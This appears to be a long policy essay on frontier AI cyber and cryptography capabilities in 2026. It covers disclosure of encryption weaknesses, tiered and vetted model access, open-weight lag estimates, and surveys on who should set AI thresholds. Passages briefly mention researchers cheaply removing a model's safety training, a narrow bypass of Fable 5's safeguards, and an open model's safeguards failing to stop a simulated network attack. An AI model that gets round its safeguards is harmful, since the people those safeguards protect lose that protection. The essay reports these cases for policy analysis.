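In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws without human help, and withheld the model from the public. A company that gives up sales is more believable than one that attaches a warning to a product launch, although a restricted model can also attract attention and valuable customers. AISI's tests on a simulated company network provided some independent confirmation.

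In May the US government agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* described a "sharp change" from a White House policy of prioritizing rapid innovation. A day earlier, other outlets had reported that the administration was considering taking executive action on cybersecurity and requiring clearance before new models were released.

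The evidence that Mythos Preview prompted the change is circumstantial. The change came within weeks of the announcement, and the reported plans concerned cybersecurity, the subject of the demonstration. But the Axios account does not mention the model, and officials attributed the renegotiated agreements to the commerce secretary's directives and the president's AI action plan. Anthropic and OpenAI had had testing agreements since 2024, and CAISI, the government's testing centre, had continued its evaluations even when the administration was emphasising speed. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April, also had similar results on AISI's simulated network, so officials would have had reason to worry even if Anthropic had announced nothing.

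The announcement probably made the change more urgent or easier to defend, but the timing doesn't prove that the announcement caused it. Better evidence would be records of when the negotiations with the three companies began, or accounts from the officials involved. If the talks were well advanced by early April, Mythos Preview could have affected little more than their final weeks.

### A withdrawal in July

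Anthropic's next demonstrations with the model had a clearer effect. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes two improved attacks on methods for protecting data, neither of which affected systems in use. One was on a version of AES, a very common encryption method, with fewer rounds of scrambling than the standard version. The other significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message.

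HAWK had been open to attack by other researchers since 2022 and had passed two rounds of expert review. Its designers withdrew it 17 hours after an attack on it was publicly announced. But Anthropic had told them about the attack in June, as qtonicquantum points out in the newsletter *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS*, so they had weeks to check the mathematics before anyone else saw it.

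The designers' withdrawal is better evidence than a neutral expert's praise would have been, because they had the most to lose by agreeing. This was also an easy case for a demonstration, because the claim was mathematical, a small group could check it completely, and no company or government had to replace anything.

### The lattice papers

The results Anthropic published on 30 November were about encryption methods that governments had already adopted. A large quantum computer could break much of the encryption that now protects the internet, so the United States has approved replacements that should resist one. Two of these, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Breaking the encryption requires finding certain points in a lattice, which is very hard. The American standards use lattices with a repeating algebraic structure, which makes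 encryption faster but might also give an attacker something to exploit.

Rumours circulated well before the papers came out. Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, traces much of the early talk to a misreading of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had written that AI companies were almost certainly "sitting on one or more bombshells". Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that people on social media falsely claimed that someone had broken RSA, one of the most widely used encryption methods.

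Anthropic sent drafts to the US government and several independent cryptographers on 16 November. Some of these cryptographers belonged to a new panel of 21, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which says it advises on how to disclose a break and communicate with the people affected. CIRG announced itself only the weekend before publication. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, reported its launch on 29 November, when there was still no public evidence of a practical break.

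An unreleased version of Claude had produced the results. One of the four papers described a quantum attack on certain structured lattices, and the other three supported the security of lattice systems. The proofs are machine-checked, so nobody had to take Anthropic's word that they were correct. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) considers what the results meant for real systems.

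The new attack is fast in a theoretical sense. As the size of each structured component, *n*, grows, the attack's cost grows much more slowly than cryptographers had expected. Two simplified formulas show how large such a difference can be:

- If the cost is 2ⁿ, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 multiplies it by 2²⁵⁶, a number with 78 digits.
- If the cost is *n* raised to the power log₂ *n*, the same doubling takes it from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹, which is only about 131,000 times as much.

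The actual formula has other factors that make the attack hopeless at the sizes people use. CIRG estimates that attacking even the smallest versions of the standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. Older attacks need vastly less computation and are still wildly impractical. Raising *n* would help the new attack most, but the two standards keep *n* fixed at 256 and gain strength by adding components. Mathematicians can weaken the assumption behind an encryption method without breaking the method, and Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, thinks many people missed this distinction that week.

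The panel expected others to improve the attack soon but could not say whether the improvements would threaten real systems. It recommended continuing the move to the new standards, using the strongest versions practical, and approving more methods based on different mathematics. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic itself was somewhat less confident in structured lattices over the long run, though it still rated the two standards among the strongest available.

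On 3 December the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is responsible for the standards, said it had assessed the results Anthropic reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards (NIST, 2026). It told organisations to move to them faster.

Within about two and a half weeks, a company had shared a worrying result, outside experts had examined it, and the responsible agency had reached a view. The review was not fully independent, since Anthropic chose who saw the drafts first. But publication allowed any other cryptographer to disagree, and the panel's critics had access to everything its conclusions depended on.

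The assessment also dealt with a general weakness of demonstrations. Anthropic said it had found no better attacks using ordinary computers on mainstream lattice systems, which is reassuring only if it tried hard to find them. CIRG urged AI companies to publish what they had tried, which systems had resisted, and how much effort they had put into each.

### The discoveries nobody published

On 2 December, two days after the lattice papers appeared, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the national cyber director's office warned that American companies had disclosed separate discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". In a joint statement published by the NSA, they said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but urged industry and government to upgrade quickly.

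The joint statement did not name the affected methods, and at first it was unclear whether it referred to the lattice papers. Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026) reports that the NSA separately told operators of classified and military systems to find and remove several unapproved methods, without saying that anyone had broken them. The agency's notice called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026). The joint statement was calmer, and readers had to reconcile the two themselves.

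Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the internet's encryption while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect the new standards. The companies had reported them to the government and restricted access to the findings, and they would not publish their methods.

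The reaction was much larger than it was to the lattice papers. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* reports that eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, publicly backed a faster transition. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their transitions forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that Google and the software group Mozilla also sped up their transitions and that the price of bitcoin fell sharply.

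The warning created common knowledge without a public demonstration. A bank could see that its suppliers and competitors had received the same advice, though it could not check the reason for it. People acted because they trusted the agencies and companies, or at least thought it unlikely that so many would ask for expensive work without good reason. The government also had little resistance to overcome, since President Trump had already signed an executive order in June to speed up the same transition.

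Because of the secrecy, specialists tried to infer the affected methods from hints in the official guidance, as the independent security expert Soghoian (2026) describes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. A technology executive whose company had received a briefing called the matter serious, while a former NSA official said people were reading too much into it. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) found experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still wanted businesses to upgrade. Soghoian fears that panic will lead to rushed upgrades that take important systems down.

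Whether people stay calm or panic depends on more than whether a weakness is published. The lattice attack was harmless in practice, which is partly why Anthropic could publish it and why the experts were so relaxed. The unpublished weaknesses may be worse. Publishing those in full might have reduced rumours but led to more theft.

| Case | What it showed | Who could check it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
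| Bird flu, 2011 | Airborne spread between ferrets | An advisory board, then any scientist | A research pause and a US review policy |
| Toxic molecules, 2022 | A program could propose them | Nobody tested the new molecules | Debate, with little sign of new rules |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Unaided discovery and use of software flaws | AISI, in a simulation | More US testing, for reasons that remain unclear |
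| HAWK, July 2026 | A weakness in a proposed method | Its designers, then anyone | The designers withdrew it |
| Lattice papers, November 2026 | A theoretical quantum attack | Outside cryptographers and NIST, then anyone | The standards stayed in place |
| Unpublished weaknesses, December 2026 | No public evidence | The companies, the government and people they briefed | A much faster transition |

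### Whether to publish

The usual complaint about demonstrations is that they help attackers. To reduce that risk, software researchers normally tell the maker about a flaw privately, allow time for a repair, often about 90 days, and then publish. Anthropic followed the same pattern with HAWK. This practice works less well for widely used encryption, because nobody can repair the mathematics. Thousands of organisations have to replace the method, and US agencies had until 2035 to finish.

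A secret may not last that long. Anthropic and OpenAI found their weaknesses separately, which suggests that other capable developers could find them too. A source in Geo News cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If that is right, a Chinese company might have a model of similar ability by early March 2027, before Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish their own transitions. The company would still have to look in the right place, but it would know from the public warning that there is something to find. Withholding the method and warning defenders early still give them a head start.

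Another objection is that researchers stage demonstrations under favourable conditions. Tests have used ferrets instead of people and a simulated network with no security team, and the AES result applied to a weakened version of the cipher. Researchers have good reason to use such conditions, since more realistic tests may be dangerous or impossible, but audiences tend to remember the result and forget the conditions. Independent replication helps when the second team varies the conditions. Repeating the same test can confirm the result, but it doesn't show whether the result would hold outside the laboratory.

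Developers also benefit commercially when people believe their models are powerful. This gives readers good reason to distrust a company's summary of its own results, but little reason to distrust a proof that anyone can check. The motive would matter more for the unpublished weaknesses if only the companies had vouched for them, but the government did too. The government has its own interests, though, because the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them.

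Published demonstrations are also a skewed sample, because the results that developers can safely publish tend to be the ones least useful to an attacker. A threshold based only on them would miss some of the most dangerous abilities. One remedy is to let outside experts see the secret results. Soghoian wants the government to brief cryptographers and allow them to talk, and to have NIST rather than the NSA speak for it. The cryptographers could confirm how serious a weakness was without describing the method, much as the lattice panel did for published results.

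Geo News reports that the NSA is considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive AI work on encryption and to require that it see significant findings first. It also reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused such research at the agency's request. On 8 December, Barrett (2026) wrote in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the NSA disputes reports that it asked for a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that the government should decide who sees such work and when. Some of the cryptographers best able to check the results are not American, and a source told Reuters that some of them could lose access even to their own work.

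## Wide access against help to harmful actors

A secret method of breaking encryption is useful mainly to attackers, but a model that can find flaws in software also helps developers find flaws in their own code. Restricting such a model keeps it from thieves and also from companies, hospitals and volunteer programmers who could use it to protect themselves.

### What wide access offers

Defence against attacks is the most urgent reason to release a capable model widely. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June about 50 partners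 had used the model to find more than 10,000 serious flaws. The company expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need the most advanced cyber abilities, but it had admitted only about 200.

Wide access also lets outsiders check developers' claims. One reason other scientists can't repeat developers' uplift trials is that they would need a model without safeguards. With open weights, they can remove the safeguards themselves, study the model's internals as well as its answers, and publish an embarrassing result without losing access. For closed models, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) presents safe harbours, which are legal protections for outside evaluators, as a way to learn more than developers disclose. But these protections are little help to a tester who can't get access to the model.

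Restricting access also affects competition. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes organisations spending two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. The launch partners included Google, Microsoft, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which all sell security products, and a small firm competing with them had to work without the model. Axios points out that selective access also lets developers make money from models they consider too dangerous for the public.

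Small groups and countries with no frontier developer have their own reasons to want open weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language, which has almost no commercial market. Farmers in East Africa diagnose disease in cassava plants with a model that runs on a phone without a signal, and a Swiss public consortium trained a national model and released all of it. But none of these groups needs a model that can break into a company's network, so their examples support open weights for most models but don't settle whether the most dangerous ones should be open too.

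Dependence on a foreign supplier is a stronger argument at the frontier. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to cut off every customer to comply. A European hospital that relied on either model for its defences would have lost access with almost no notice, but it would have kept a model that ran on its own computers.

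### What it gives to attackers

A developer that opens a model to a million people can't choose who they are. If one user in 100,000 wants to commit a serious crime with it, that makes ten people, and each of them can attack thousands of targets.

Paid access at least lets the developer look for those ten people and cut them off. Toh and Jain (2026) write in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that a developer who publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor its use, withdraw access, update the safeguards or retire the model. They cite researchers who removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter model with less than $200 of computing. After such a change, the developer's own tests may no longer apply to the model people are using. Anterola and colleagues likewise treat open weights as potentially more harmful than ordinary public access.

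Attackers may not need to remove a model's safeguards, since Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting AISI's simulated attack. Moonshot has since published the model's weights, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, so the company can't fix the safeguards in copies people have downloaded.

Developers have a good reason to start with narrow access, because they can widen it later but can't take back weights they have published. But waiting can also do permanent damage. For example, criminals might steal a hospital's records through a flaw that the hospital could have found with the model, and that theft can't be undone.

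### One limit for capability and another for access

In June 2026, Anthropic released the same class of model under two sets of restrictions. The public got Fable 5, which passed risky questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Members of Project Glasswing got Mythos 5, which had fewer restrictions. The two would rate much the same under a threshold based only on what a model can do, although a criminal could do far more with Mythos 5.

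Toh and Jain propose separate limits. One caps how capable any system may be, whoever uses it. The other caps the breadth of access, *X*, which runs from 0 (nobody) to 1 (anyone can download the model anonymously):

*X* ≤ *B*(*C*, *A*, *D*, *S*)

Here *C* is the model's capability, *A* is how independently it acts, *D* is how serious the consequences are in the field where people use it, and *S* reflects its purpose and the evidence that it is safe. The permitted breadth, *B*, shrinks as *C*, *A* or *D* rises and grows with better evidence of safety. *B* reaches zero at the maximum permitted capability.

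Under this proposal, systems would fall into three tiers. Models for learning could have open weights. Models for research and development would require identity checks that become stricter as capability rises. Only vetted organisations could use the most capable models, whose weights would stay private. Each system would go in the highest tier that any single factor indicates, so a model of middling ability that could run for days with authority over outside systems would probably belong in the top tier.

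The proposal separates two questions that a capability threshold combines, but it gives no values for *B*. Setting them would require the same uncertain estimates of harm as a risk threshold, and somebody would still have to decide how much harm to accept. The top tier also covers models "at or near the frontier", which moves every few months. Within months of a model being placed in that tier, an equally capable one may be available to download, and restricting the older model would then protect hardly anyone.

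### Vetted access in practice

Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April to eleven launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available. Participants could use the model for defensive work, such as finding flaws and testing their own systems. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

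In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries to join Project Glasswing, mostly ones whose software many others rely on. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access. OpenAI similarly gave vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer restrictions than the public one.

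The table summarizes the terms of the three tiers that Anthropic introduced in October, from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | User limit | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised attacks that test a system's defences | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
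| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Every tier forbids extortion, mass destruction of data and physical damage. Anthropic normally keeps users' data to look for misuse, which gives it some chance of catching an approved user who turns out to be dishonest.

Anthropic applies the same principle in biology, where its policy exempts vetted users from its filters. The defensive argument is weaker there because a security team that finds a flaw in its own software can often repair it within days, while a laboratory that learns how someone could make a virus more dangerous may need years to develop a treatment. A stronger reason for vetted access in biology is that the filters can interrupt ordinary medical research.

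All these arrangements need filters good enough to separate public access from vetted access. In November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused "the general release of new frontier models" because its misuse classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests, were not yet good enough for more capable models (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). He added that the company had limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. The pause is an example of a developer treating a capability as acceptable under one release condition but not another. But Amodei gives no measurable standard for the filters in the passage, so the public can't tell how close they are to being good enough.

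### Who gets in and who can object

Anthropic vets applicants for the two lower tiers itself. It reviews every application for the top tier with the US government, so a foreign company that wants top-tier access to test its own country's power grid must go through that joint review.

Some of the people shut out have done nothing wrong. An independent researcher can't rise above the lowest tier, however skilled they are. A small testing firm without the usual industry credentials must show that it registered as a business at least a year ago and employs at least two certified testers. Anthropic also considers the laws where an organisation operates and the risk that somebody could force the organisation to hand over access. Anthropic is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

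These are sensible precautions, but a hospital can't change the laws of its country, and criminals attack hospitals there too. Timing also matters, because members of Project Glasswing move into the top tier without new approval for the current models, while later applicants must go through an in-depth review.

A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days with better evidence, but Anthropic decides again, and the programme's published terms offer no appeal to anyone outside the company. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

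Anthropic itself complained of unfair treatment when the government ordered it to suspend access in June. The government gave no details of the security concern in its letter. Anthropic believed the order was based on a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards, which exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases. But it wanted a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and the applicants it has rejected could reasonably ask Anthropic for the same.

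Giving the decision to a government would not by itself make access fairer. The June order excluded people by nationality, including Anthropic's foreign employees, even if they had passed vetting. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order an escalation in US use of export controls on AI. Anthropic later resumed widening access to Mythos 5.

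Toh and Jain propose that independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, set the tiers and oversee access to them. This would separate the people who decide on access from the company selling it. A national institute might still favour its own country's applicants, so foreign applicants who were refused would need somewhere else to appeal. Toh and Jain accept that the bodies would have to coordinate across borders.

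### How many months a restriction buys

A restriction on a closed model stops protecting the public once anyone can download an equally capable one. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) estimates how long that takes by counting the days from when a closed public model first reached a given score to when the weights of a model with the same score became public. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model in early December, was 64 days behind when its weights came out, and Amazon's Ergo, the leading American one, was 175 days behind.

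Other estimates are longer. Epoch AI puts the average lag in general ability since January 2026 at four months. The American testing centre CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. For cyber ability alone, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports AISI's July results for the previous version, GLM-5.2. On 70 tests of narrow cyber skills, the model was closest to a closed model released 4.3 months earlier, and on longer attacks it matched one from about seven months earlier.

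| Source | Open-weight model | Ability compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo | General | 175 days |
| Epoch AI | Best available, average for 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Digital Watch, citing CAISI | DeepSeek V4 | General | 8 months |
| Clark, citing AISI | GLM-5.2 | Narrow cyber skills | 4.3 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Long cyberattacks | About 7 months |
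| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The shorter estimates of how far open models lag may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, a forum post that compares public tests with private ones, concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Adjusting for this would raise Epoch AI's estimate from four months to nearly eight, close to CAISI's. Raschka also notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

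A general score can hide a large gap in a specific dangerous ability. Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's measure when its weights came out. Yet it could not run code of its own choosing on any of the 41 Chrome flaws in ExploitBench, while the most capable closed models in the comparison did so on 20 of them on average. The gap looks smaller on some longer attacks. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 solved part of a test on which every publicly evaluated model had scored zero at the end of 2025.

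If Mythos Preview were typical, an open-weight model would match it after six to seven months, in October or early November 2026. But the wait could be about twice as long if Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend at turning flaws into working attacks, as one outside analysis found. In June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027.

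### Training on rivals' answers

A developer can shorten the lag by distillation, training its model on a stronger model's answers. American developers have accused Chinese companies of doing this, but it is unclear how much it has helped them catch up.

Most estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones use closed models that the public could query. If open models catch up mostly through distillation, a model available only to vetted users should stay ahead for longer than these estimates suggest, because rivals can't easily collect its answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did poorly on exploits. One possible mechanism is that the public versions of American models block much exploit work, so their answers offer few examples to learn from. American developers have a commercial interest in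 blaming distillation, since limits on it would hold back cheaper competitors.

Even without distillation, some developers would keep publishing weights. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Open weights let other companies run the model for their own customers, so it can reach more users than Moonshot could serve alone.

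No single government can stop the release of open models. Mozilla reports that the US government debated banning them during the summer and decided against it. A ban might have stopped Amazon from publishing Ergo on 1 December, but it would not have bound Moonshot in China or the French company Mistral, which released the weights of its Large 4 model in late October.

### Using the time

Anthropic said in June that confirming flaws, reporting them and getting repairs to users had replaced finding flaws as the slowest part of securing software. Restricting a model for six months therefore achieves little if known flaws accumulate faster than anyone can repair them. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a fund of $35 million in credits for organisations that help volunteer maintainers. The fund will pay for urgent repairs, automated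 scanning and patching that other projects can copy, and redesigns that make software resistant to whole classes of attack.

Researchers usually allow 90 days for repairs, so a six-month lead covers about two such periods, though a repair helps only if people install it. Developers can also renew the lead by giving each new model to defenders first. Those defenders would then always have tools several months ahead of anything a criminal could download, but everyone the vetting excludes would face criminals without those tools.

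The same months are less useful in biology, where no fix can be distributed overnight. The first COVID-19 vaccines took most of a year to develop and authorise, even with emergency funding. A developer that withholds a biological capability should expect someone else to release it without safeguards, perhaps within the year. The time is therefore better spent on protections that work whichever model an attacker uses, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment.

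## What experts and the public say about who should decide

In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed publicly over who could use the company's newest models. Researchers and pollsters have asked AI specialists and the public who should settle such questions. Few respondents want the companies to decide, but they agree much less about who should.

### A survey of 166 experts

In autumn 2024, Schuett and colleagues asked 379 experts to rate 98 statements about thresholds for advanced AI, and 166 people took part. About 70% of the invitations went to a network of specialists who advise the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and the rest went to AI researchers outside that network. Participants scored each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Fewer than 130 answered the question about who should set thresholds.

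| Who should set thresholds | Average score |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Companies alone | −1.43 |

"Companies alone" had the lowest average rating of all 98 statements, and "companies alone for now" the second lowest. Participants agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold (1.56). They agreed almost as strongly that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54).

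The average of −0.03 for governments and companies together probably reflects a split rather than indifference. Schuett and colleagues list the five statements with the most neutral answers and the five with the most "I don't know" answers, and this statement is on neither list. So at most 21.7% of people were neutral about it, and at most 8.7% said they didn't know. Around 70% or more took a side, and the answers on each side cancelled out in the average.

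People split over this arrangement but liked panels that include both governments and companies, probably in part because the panels also had other members. The wording may also have mattered. The statement about joint setting gave an example where governments set the outer limits and companies set the individual thresholds. The statement about panels listed possible members but not how they would reach a decision, so people could agree with it while imagining panels with very different powers. The US board that reviewed the bird flu papers settled one of them by a divided vote, but Schuett and colleagues did not ask whether an AI panel should vote, need everyone's consent or only give advice.

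Participants also did not agree much on how to set a risk threshold. They gave mild support to using expert opinion (0.63), limits from other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59), and almost none to using the risks people accept in daily life, such as driving (−0.02). Even a panel that most experts support might therefore have no agreed method for choosing a limit.

Respondents were more willing to give companies a part in testing than in setting thresholds. On average they agreed that companies should assess whether their own models exceed thresholds (0.79), though they preferred accredited outside testers (1.28). This fits the distinction between measurement and judgement, but the comparison is imperfect because only the statement about companies setting thresholds included the word "solely".

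Participants wanted advice from academics (1.43), civil society (1.28), AI companies (1.12) and the people most affected by the risks (1.04). The general public scored lowest (0.66), and some participants doubted that it had the technical knowledge to contribute.

### Where the private sector differed

People from the private sector tended to disagree that open models need separate thresholds (−0.42), while everyone else tended to agree (0.52). Both groups thought a company should tell an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold, but people from the private sector agreed much less strongly (0.50 against 1.33). They also tended to oppose using compute thresholds to select models for closer scrutiny (−0.17 against 0.79).

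All three ideas could mean more work or scrutiny for developers, so self-interest may explain the gaps. Experience running such checks could also explain them.

Only about 25 of the people who finished the survey worked in the private sector, and not all of them worked for frontier developers. The participants who agreed to be named include people from PwC and IBM as well as Google and Microsoft. Comparing two groups on 98 statements should also produce about five gaps that pass the usual 95% test by chance. These three gaps are large enough that they are probably not due to chance, but they don't show OpenAI's or Anthropic's position.

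### What the survey could not capture

The experts were not a random sample. Nearly a third worked in the United States, and another 30% in the United Kingdom or France. People who volunteer to advise an intergovernmental organisation may also be more likely than most to favour shared rules.

Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they never directly asked whether thresholds are appropriate, and that their survey may have implied that they are. An expert who would rather make companies pay for any harm they cause could say so only in the comments. Four participants complained that the format did not suit people who disagreed with the survey's assumptions.

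The answers also date from autumn 2024, when no model could complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack and the US government had not yet ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users. Experts might now want more government control because the models are more dangerous, or less control because of how that order worked out.

### An open consultation and a summit session

The OECD ran a consultation on its website at about the same time, and 45 people answered its six open questions. Twelve stressed expert assessment as a way to set thresholds, and eight stressed public consultation. They hoped that involving many groups would prevent regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the body that regulates it. The most common view, held by 26 people, was that compute thresholds should be used only alongside other kinds of threshold.

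Anyone could take part in the consultation, but the OECD promoted it by email and LinkedIn, and the respondents included prominent AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio. At least three respondents also answered the expert survey. The consultation is therefore better evidence of the reasons specialists give than of public opinion.

AISI and the OECD continued the discussion at the AI Action Summit in France in early 2025. They invited people from Google DeepMind, Meta, the Frontier Model Forum, the EU AI Office, two nonprofits, and the nuclear and aviation industries. According to the OECD's account, participants accepted that setting a threshold means deciding how safe is safe enough, a value judgement that a precise probability can hide.

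Koessler and colleagues cite an American aviation rule that failures preventing safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. Some participants thought AI was too new for a similar figure, but others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it.

Participants also warned against groupthink, because people with other expertise might rank other dangers above those in developers' frameworks. Participants wanted governments, developers, civil society, academics and the public to keep working on thresholds together. The organisers listed as an open question how to build consensus between AI specialists and everyone else.

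### What Americans tell pollsters

Pollsters seldom ask about capability thresholds. They ask about rules, testing or trust, and the answers depend heavily on the wording.

Like the experts, the public was more willing to let a company test its own models than write its own rules. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 54% of US adults surveyed by Gallup wanted the government to make the rules for AI companies, 53% wanted the companies to write a shared set together, and 16% wanted each company to make its own. People could evidently choose more than one answer, since the figures add up to more than 100%. Asked separately who should run safety tests before release, 72% chose independent experts, 48% the government and 37% each company.

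Most likely voters prefer government safety standards to company ones when a poll offers only those two choices. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank, polled 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. In AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), 62% preferred standards that the federal government sets and checks, while 24% preferred standards that companies set and check themselves. Asked about government review of the most advanced models before release, 65% wanted it to be mandatory and 22% wanted it to be voluntary. The poll had no option for people who wanted the government to set the standards and independent experts to check them.

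A week later, when Anthropic's dispute with the government was in the news, the polling company Verasight asked 1,690 adults who should generally have the final say if the government and AI companies disagree about safety. According to Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 49% chose the government, 16% chose the companies and 35% were unsure. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that Democrats and Republicans chose the government at nearly the same rate (53% and 52%), even though a Republican administration was in office.

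Verasight also asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to determine if the disputed model was safe. Thirty percent chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they didn't know enough to have an opinion. More people had a view about who should hold the authority than about who was right in that case.

### How the question changes the answer

Anthropic and Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, got very different results when they asked Americans about trust. Anthropic (2026) reports whom 51,993 Americans trusted to make decisions about the development and use of AI, based on a YouGov survey in November and December 2025. Fathom's *AI Governance* reports whom Americans trust to govern AI. Fathom surveyed 2,036 people online in January and February 2026, according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds*.

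| Whom people trust | Anthropic's survey | Fathom's survey |
|---|---|---|
| Independent experts | 43% | 71% |
| AI or technology companies | 15% | 61% |
| Federal government or its agencies | 20% | 51% |

Companies rank below the federal government in one survey and above it in the other. Fathom's earlier wording may explain the difference. According to Axios' *Americans are using and worrying about AI more than ever, survey finds* (2025), Fathom asked in 2025 whom people trusted to "ensure that AI is developed with proper guardrails". Someone might trust a company to build guardrails but not to decide what the technology should become.

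Both organisations have an interest in the subject. Anthropic is an AI company, although its survey reflects badly on AI companies. Fathom argues for a larger role for outside experts in oversight. Independent experts come first in both surveys, but "independent" is an attractive word, and it doesn't specify who would appoint or pay the experts.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked 2,000 US adults who should determine whether and how to develop it. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that respondents put international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations ahead of AI companies. The institute also scored respondents on how well they knew what AI can already do, and those with the lowest scores put AI companies first.

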